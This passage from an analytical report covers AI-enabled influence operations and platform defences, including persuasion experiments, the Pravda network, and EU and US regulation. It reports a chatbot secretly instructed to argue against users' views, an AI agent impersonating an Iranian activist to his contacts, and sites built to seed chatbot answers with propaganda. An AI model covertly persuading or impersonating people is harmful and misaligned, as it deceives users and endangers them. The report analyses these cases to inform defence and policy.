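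A small outlet may not have 100,000 readers, so the checks could make the scheme pointless for a commercial firm. OpenAI thought Bogus Bylines looked like the work of such a firm, though it could not identify the operator. But a government at war might well pay $1,000 for an article. Synthetic video has made a video call weaker proof than it used to be, so the bank account is probably the better check.

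There seems to be no published test of how well such checks work. OpenAI counted the articles that editors accepted, but nobody has counted the pitches they rejected. Some sites also publish posts without an editor reviewing them first, as in the community section of the American political site Daily Kos, where one of the Iranian personas posted.

Companies as well as states send false pitches. *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Movchan Agency pitched stories to journalists through invented publicists, some with AI-generated faces. Editors therefore have a reason to check identities even if they never expect to hear from an intelligence service. These checks also burden honest freelancers, especially those who write about a dangerous government. An editor can reduce that burden by learning a writer's real name privately and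 printing a pseudonym.

### Persuading one person at a time

An operator who wants to influence particular people may not need to publish anything. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, the Chinese company discussed earlier for its work in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, though there is no public confirmation that the government controls it directly, according to Defense One (2025). The Record reports that GoLaxy collects millions of data points from social platforms, builds psychological profiles from them, and uses generative AI to tailor messages.

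In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the researchers said they had found profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress, more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders, and more than 5,000 accounts belonging to Taiwanese people. They saw signs that GoLaxy was preparing to expand to the United States, but its active work seemed confined to the Indo-Pacific. The company denied providing technical support for activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The documents show what GoLaxy collected and intended, but not whether a tailored message ever changed anyone's mind.

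Experiments give a better idea of how persuasive such messages could be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people argued for British policy positions in text chats with paid participants. The human persuaders included canvassers from a fundraising firm and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with the shift after a chat unrelated to politics.

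| Persuader | Shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply and wrote them almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. In a separate test, AI raised donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

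When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision to donate. Participants had also agreed to talk, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A stranger on the internet would struggle to arrange such a conversation.

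In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use rather than in arranged conversations. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for a month before the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

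The open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, which is within the margin of error. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opening to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, although the researchers had chosen a topic with many links to everyday life and added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But even among people the chatbot did try to persuade, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of that of the open conversation, probably because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words per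 covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Users who had the covert chatbot were more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it. The participants knew they were in a study, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

The experiment is most relevant to a company that controls a chatbot, or to someone who gains control of one. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could catch such a company by regularly asking its chatbot the same questions and checking whether the answers change. That seems feasible, because covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. In May 2025, users quickly noticed when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations.

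### Limits on messages from strangers

An influence operator normally doesn't control a popular chatbot, so it has to approach people from fake accounts, and the difficulty is getting them into a conversation. These accounts can argue openly and hide only who is behind them, so each conversation may be closer to the 21-point result than to the 1-point one.

Suppose an operator messages 100,000 strangers and 1,000 of them stay for a full conversation. If the open-conversation result carried over, 210 of them would change sides. If opinions then faded as they did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 30 would still hold the new view ten months later. That is trivial in a national election, but it could matter if the 1,000 were party officials or members of a small exile community.

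A platform can limit how many strangers an account may message. If the limit is 20, an operator needs 5,000 accounts to message 100,000 people. Those accounts cost $500 at ten cents each and $25,000 at five dollars each, so the higher price raises the cost of one lasting change of opinion from about $17 to about $830. Private conversations don't spread through sharing, so halving the number of messages only halves the number of opinions changed.

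A limit on the length and speed of messages to strangers is also worth testing. In the experiment, holding the AI to human speed cut its effect by about 30%. Such a speed limit would hardly affect people, who already write at that speed. The AI would still be as persuasive as a coached debater, and one operator could still run thousands of slow conversations at once. Both limits would hinder journalists, organisers and charities that contact strangers for good reasons. There seems to be no published trial of either limit against a real campaign.

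Neither would have stopped an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. The operators had also collected data from more than 500 channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation and arrest history. The contacts already trusted the activist, so the best defence is probably to confirm his identity some other way, such as with a phone call. An impostor is a serious danger to someone in Iran with an arrest record, even if the conversation changes no opinions.

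### Pages written for chatbots

People increasingly ask chatbots about the news, and many chatbots search the web before they answer. An operator can publish pages for these chatbots to find, even if no person visits them.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a set of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. VIGINUM exposed it in early 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Since the sites attracted few readers, the non-profit suggested that the real targets were AI models.

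Two audits from 2025 reached different conclusions about whether this works. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and about a third of their answers repeated the claims. Some questions were neutral, but others assumed that the claim was true or asked for material to promote it. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the sites were unreliable. They attributed these answers to "data voids", subjects with so little reliable information that a search returns whatever exists.

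The audits' different methods help explain the gap between their headline figures. NewsGuard chose claims that the network had pushed, and some of its questions invited a false answer, so it measured something close to the worst case. Alyukov and colleagues' figures are probably closer to what an ordinary user would have seen. Both audits tested chatbots that newer models have since replaced, so neither gives a current rate.

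Chatbots can limit a propaganda network's influence by weighting sources, as platforms can when ranking posts. If a chatbot's search finds 100 pages from the network and some reliable pages, and the chatbot relies on each page in proportion to its weight, then giving the network's pages less weight makes the answer depend less on them.

| Reliable pages on the subject | Network's share if every page counts once | Network's share if its pages count one-hundredth |
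|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 95% | 17% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Weighting helps most on obscure subjects that still have a few good sources. When a subject has none, the whole answer comes from the network whatever its weight, so the chatbot needs a rule that lets it decline to answer or warn that it found only unreliable pages. Fact-checkers can also help by publishing a page on the claim, even if very few people read it.

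The evidence that weighting sources works comes mostly from web search and TrustRank. Neither 2025 audit compared a chatbot with and without source weights. Weighting would also disadvantage small honest outlets, as it does newcomers when a platform weights accounts.

Other groups seem to be trying the same approach. A marketing firm working for the Israeli government created a fake American think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which published more than 100 unsigned reports in just over a week (Orr Bueno, 2026, *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*). The apparent aim was to influence search engines and AI assistants. LKM Company, the French agency behind GTG-54002, also wrote its articles to raise its sites' search rankings.

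Brandt reports that Meta found the Burke Institute's operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. A chatbot that weighted sources only by website would give those papers the same weight as the real ones. To discount them, it would have to consider the author or the reviewing journal, which is harder to do automatically than recognising a web address.

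### What the Breakout Scale misses

The Breakout Scale gives low grades to operations that target only a few people. Anthropic assigned Category Two to the operation that impersonated the Iranian activist, because it distributed its material through the group's own media and supporting accounts. That rating does not account for the private conversations, which were probably the most dangerous part. If a company secretly instructed its chatbot to push a political view, the scale would have no obvious category for it, since nobody would be passing anything on.

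Another of Anthropic's cases was aimed at an even smaller audience. An operator whom the company linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates used Claude to write testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, and instructed it not to mention the UAE in either speech. The operator also impersonated a real Swiss organisation to publish human-rights reports. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three, mainly because of the roughly 300 fake social media accounts that supported it. Anthropic's summary describes the testimony as delivered in a live session, but in its detailed account the company says it could not confirm that any of it reached its intended audience. If the operation persuaded a few diplomats, it may have succeeded even if the social media posts had no effect.

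High grades can mislead as well. Bogus Bylines reached Category Four because real outlets published its articles, even if few people read them. The responses of fact-checkers and officials to Dark Clark's forgeries are part of the evidence for its impact, but a prompt denial may have stopped a rumour from spreading further.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* calls for measures that also work for campaigns without large audiences, and the persuasion studies suggest one. Velez and colleagues recommend measuring both how often people encounter persuasive content in ordinary use and how much it persuades them. For a campaign of private messages, that would mean counting the people who stayed for a real conversation and surveying some of them again months later. Only the platform can count these conversations, and it can't read them if the service is encrypted.

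Auditors could measure the effect of pages aimed at chatbots by asking the chatbots a fixed set of neutral questions every month and recording how often the answers repeat the campaign's claims. They would need to publish how they chose the questions, since the choice probably explains much of the difference between the two Pravda audits. An investigator could also check whether later reports or resolutions quote testimony given at the UN. This would take a researcher a few days of reading and would provide information that view counts for the 300 accounts cannot.

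## Why platforms adopt or drop these measures

Only a platform can limit how many strangers an account may message or how far a post can spread. But platforms earn more when people see and share more, so many denial defences cost them money.

### What a limit costs the company

Social media companies make most of their money from advertising, and they have fewer places to show ads when people are less active. One of the few public figures on lost activity comes from January 2018, when Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that changes including showing fewer viral videos had cut time on the site by about 50 million hours a day. That was an average of about two minutes for each of Facebook's roughly 1.4 billion daily users. The company's revenue that quarter was still 47% higher than a year earlier, so lost time doesn't translate directly into lost revenue, at least at a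 company growing that fast.

A narrow measure costs a platform less than a broad one. Facebook's pop-up on COVID-19 links reduced total views by 0.44%. A hypothetical platform with $10 billion a year in advertising revenue would lose $44 million a year if revenue fell in proportion to views. The pop-up cut views of false posts by much more, but a platform earns nothing from that reduction. The public gets most of the benefit, while the company bears the cost and may lose users to a rival without a similar measure.

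Takedowns reduce engagement less than sharing limits do. X lost almost no engagement by suspending the data-centre accounts, because hardly anyone had read their posts, and it could announce the removal as a success. A sharing limit reduces everyone's activity and gives the company nothing to announce. This probably explains part of the preference for detection, though no company seems to have said so. Some denial defences avoid this loss of engagement. Ignoring bought likes shouldn't make real people spend less time on a site, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge concluded that platforms could rank posts differently without giving up engagement.

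### Why companies reversed course

Twitter said it withdrew its quote prompt because the prompt hadn't made people more thoughtful. This shows that the company judged the prompt by the quality of what people shared. The prompt slowed sharing, which is what a denial defence needs, but that wasn't enough for Twitter to keep it. The company did not disclose any effect on revenue, so we can't tell whether money played a part.

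At Facebook the evidence of a commercial motive is stronger. In November 2020 the *New York Times* reported that the company had tested demoting posts it predicted users would call "bad for the world". People opened Facebook less often, and the company approved a weaker version. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook had changed how it ranked political and health posts, and that Zuckerberg had resisted extending the change to other subjects. According to an internal memo, the company would not extend it if doing so significantly reduced its main measure of engagement.

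Facebook's reason for withdrawing its "break the glass" measures is disputed. Szymielewicz (2026), in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, counts 63 of them before the 2020 election, including the demotion of posts with keywords about voter fraud. Facebook said it turned some off as warning signs faded. Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked many of its internal documents, said in 2021 that it did so "to prioritize growth over safety". Szymielewicz points out that outsiders still know very little about what the measures changed, so neither account is easy to check.

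Meta's decision to end fact-checking in the United States in January 2025 seems to have been largely political. Zuckerberg called the fact-checkers too politically biased and described the recent election as a "cultural tipping point" towards speech. Meta also estimated that one or two of every ten of its removals might have been mistakes. The decision ended Meta's practice of reducing the reach of posts that fact-checkers had rated false as well.

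X's withdrawal from shared threat work has a commercial and a political explanation. When one company tells others about an influence network, its rivals get most of the benefit. By early 2024, such contacts had also become a political liability. DiResta gives an example from the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project on the 2020 election that she helped run. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which worked against foreign propaganda, sent the project 15 tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The researchers thought nine worth passing to a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what the project sent. A senior State Department official has since called this "censorship-by-proxy". DiResta is defending her own work, but she links to the documents.

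These cases suggest that a voluntary measure lasts only while it suits the company. What suits the company can change with its owner, its growth or the government in power.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), known as the Digital Services Act, is meant to make platforms' decisions about these measures less voluntary. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess the "systemic risks" of their design and use, both at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

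One of the risks is "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", a phrase that *Systemic Risk in Digital Services* (2024) quotes from the law. The text in Prighter's *Article 34* also requires the companies to consider how "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" affects each risk. Harm to freedom of expression is also a systemic risk, so a platform that capped resharing would have to assess how the cap harmed honest speech.

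Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. Prighter's *Article 35 Mitigation of risks* reproduces the list of options, which includes changing a service's design and adapting its recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees. Measures "may include" these, so the law doesn't oblige a platform to adopt any particular denial defence. A company could rely on takedowns if it could show that they were enough. In 2024 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, issued election guidelines suggesting that platforms reduce the reach of posts that fact-checkers have rated false and of posts from accounts that repeatedly spread disinformation. Both suggestions depend on judging content or authors, so they are closer to detection than to denial.

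The first reports under these rules had little substance. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls the publication of assessments and audits by nineteen platforms and search engines an important step towards transparency, but Szymielewicz reports that civil society groups found them full of recycled material and focused on content moderation, with little about design.

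The Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, is supposed to publish best practices every year. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) finds that the Board identified none in its first report and declined to judge whether platforms were complying. A company could not have learned from that report whether a forwarding limit would satisfy Article 35.

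### X's badge and TikTok's feed

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, against X, for three breaches: a deceptive paid badge, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The fine did not rest on the duty to reduce systemic risk, so the Commission didn't have to show that an influence campaign had used the badge or that anyone with a badge had posted something false.

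X has since changed the badge's label from "verified" to "premium", according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). In *Renting credibility* (2026), written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti argue that X should also change how its algorithm treats the badge. The algorithm matters more than the label for influence campaigns, because an operator who pays for prominence gets it whatever the badge is called. The Commission's wider investigation of X, which covers information manipulation, began in December 2023 and was still unfinished in July 2026.

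The November 2026 case against TikTok goes further into how the platform ranks videos. The Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok failed to assess and reduce the risk that its "For You" feed leads people into long runs of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. One official said the case was "addressing a business model". TikTok can still contest the findings, and a confirmed breach could cost it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

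The Commission's case against TikTok concerns mental health, and it does not accuse the platform of helping an influence campaign. It could still matter for denial defences, because the Commission is treating the design of a feed, rather than any single post, as a possible breach. Isola (2026) argues in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the findings have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. The remedy might also help a little against manipulation. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want, and fake accounts can't state another person's preferences, though they could still make a video look popular.

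In 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election after the little-known candidate Călin Georgescu surged with the help of a TikTok campaign that Romanian intelligence linked to foreign interference. The Commission then opened a separate case on TikTok's recommender systems and the risk of "coordinated inauthentic manipulation", according to EFF, an American digital rights group. Szymielewicz wrote in February 2026 that the investigation was still open and that nobody outside knew what, if anything, TikTok had changed since. The case has already taken more than a year, much longer than the weeks an election takes.

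The US government also resists EU enforcement. X appealed against its fine in February, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support the appeal. The department alleged "regulatory overreach", and the Commission replied that it has "a lot of evidence" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The State Department had earlier sanctioned five people, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. An American platform that contests enforcement can now expect its own government's help.

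### What American law allows

The United States has no comparable law. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* describes how prosecutors use sanctions and money-laundering laws against foreign bot networks one case at a time. Several states require operators of automated accounts to disclose them, but in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

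The main constitutional obstacle to rules on reach comes from the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Florida and Texas had restricted large platforms from removing or demoting users' posts, partly because legislators believed the companies suppressed conservative views. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform makes protected editorial choices when it selects and ranks posts for a feed under its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices to improve the balance of opinion.

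A platform may therefore cap reshares or discount new accounts, and drop the rule the next day. A law that ordered it to rank posts by agreement between political opponents would probably fail, because the aim would be to change the mix of speech that people see. A limit that applies regardless of content, such as a maximum number of chats per forward, would be more likely to survive because courts apply a less strict test to such rules. The government would still have to show that the limit served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Opponents could cite the Facebook experiment in which removing reshares had no detectable effect on beliefs. The Court also left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without any content standards.

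Laws that add friction to foreign sources can be unconstitutional. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card requesting it. The card took little effort, but the Court held that requiring it abridged the addressee's First Amendment rights. A government order requiring an extra tap before people could read foreign state media would face the same objection, but a private company's own decision to add the tap would not.

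The federal government has also closed much of its own work on foreign influence. The Global Engagement Center lost its authority in December 2024, and the State Department shut its successor the following April. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Platforms lost a source of tips about operators, which weakens detection, though reshare caps work without tips. DiResta notes that a State Department contractor has since advertised for researchers to analyse foreign propaganda and map bot networks, which is similar to the work of the closed offices and her former institute.

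### Free speech under each approach

A denial defence doesn't require anyone to decide which opinions are acceptable or to accuse a speaker of working for a foreign government. Opponents of data centres had to answer that accusation because of accounts that almost nobody had read. If X had given all new accounts little reach, the posts would have failed, and there would have been no announcement for others to use against genuine opponents.

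But a rule that applies to every account also burdens genuine users. In the earlier example of a platform with 100 million accounts, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate wrongly flagged 999,000 genuine users. If all audiences are the same size, a limit that reduces each genuine user's audience by 1% causes the same total loss as suspending those 999,000 people. Spreading the loss seems much fairer, since nobody is silenced. However, people who lose a little reach will probably never find out, whereas a suspended person knows and can appeal.

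Viewpoint-neutral rules can also affect political sides differently. Twitter's quote prompt reduced retweets of liberal news outlets about four times as much as those of conservative ones. This can happen without anyone intending it, but a company that predicted the effect could choose the measure that suited its owner's politics.

The main free-speech objection to denial concerns the power to set limits, whether governments or companies hold it. ADF International, a legal advocacy group, argues that under the DSA the Commission defines the rules, investigates and imposes penalties without meaningful checks. X's appeal shows that a court can review a decision, although a company may change its service long before the court rules. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* proposes that the Commission, which is bound to respect free expression, should set procedures and let civil society develop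 the standards over time. That would make it harder for officials to favour a viewpoint, but it would be slow, and well-funded groups would probably have the most influence.

Limiting the reach of posts can draw platforms into legal disputes. During Brazil's 2026 presidential runoff, the electoral court ordered Meta not to limit the reach of candidates' posts without justification and ruled that recommending candidates by algorithm was illegal, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). Meta blamed technical failures for the incidents. In such a dispute, a platform can more easily show that it treated candidates alike if it applies a fixed, published limit than if it adjusts reach privately.

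### What an independent audit would need

An auditor would first need the rule in writing, with its exemptions and the date of every change. Some thresholds can be public. WhatsApp, for example, tells users its forwarding limit, and knowing it doesn't help anyone exceed it in one step. But if platforms published the exact weight they give each kind of account, sellers would know which accounts to produce, so those figures should probably go only to auditors.

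The auditor would also need a control group, which only the platform can supply. Suppose 5% of users share a false post in a given week and a prompt lowers this to 4.87%. This is a relative reduction of 2.6%, the same as Facebook's accuracy reminders achieved among recent sharers of misinformation. A study would need about 440,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, whereas the Prosocial Ranking Challenge recruited fewer than 10,000 in total.

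Withholding a protection from a control group can harm the people in it. Martin describes an internal TikTok review that found the company had withheld a protection against repeated harmful content from about 10% of its users, including a 16-year-old who later killed himself. An auditor should therefore limit how long a test runs and stop it early if the protected group is clearly doing better.

The results should include separate figures for political groups, languages and new accounts, since an average would have hidden the uneven effect of Twitter's prompt. Auditors should also try to beat the rule by buying accounts and engagement, as the NATO researchers did. Auditors may not need the source code, because Commission officials told reporters they had tested TikTok's feed without the exact algorithm, using internal documents and about 20,000 videos.

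Under the DSA, platforms pay for their own yearly audits, which gives auditors a reason to keep the client happy. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and bill the platform. X's plan to correct the breaches for which it was fined will test the limits of the present system. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X must carry out any recommendation its external auditor makes. The Board for Digital Services still judged the audit arrangements insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan in July after clarifying several points, and X has six months to implement it before submitting the audit.
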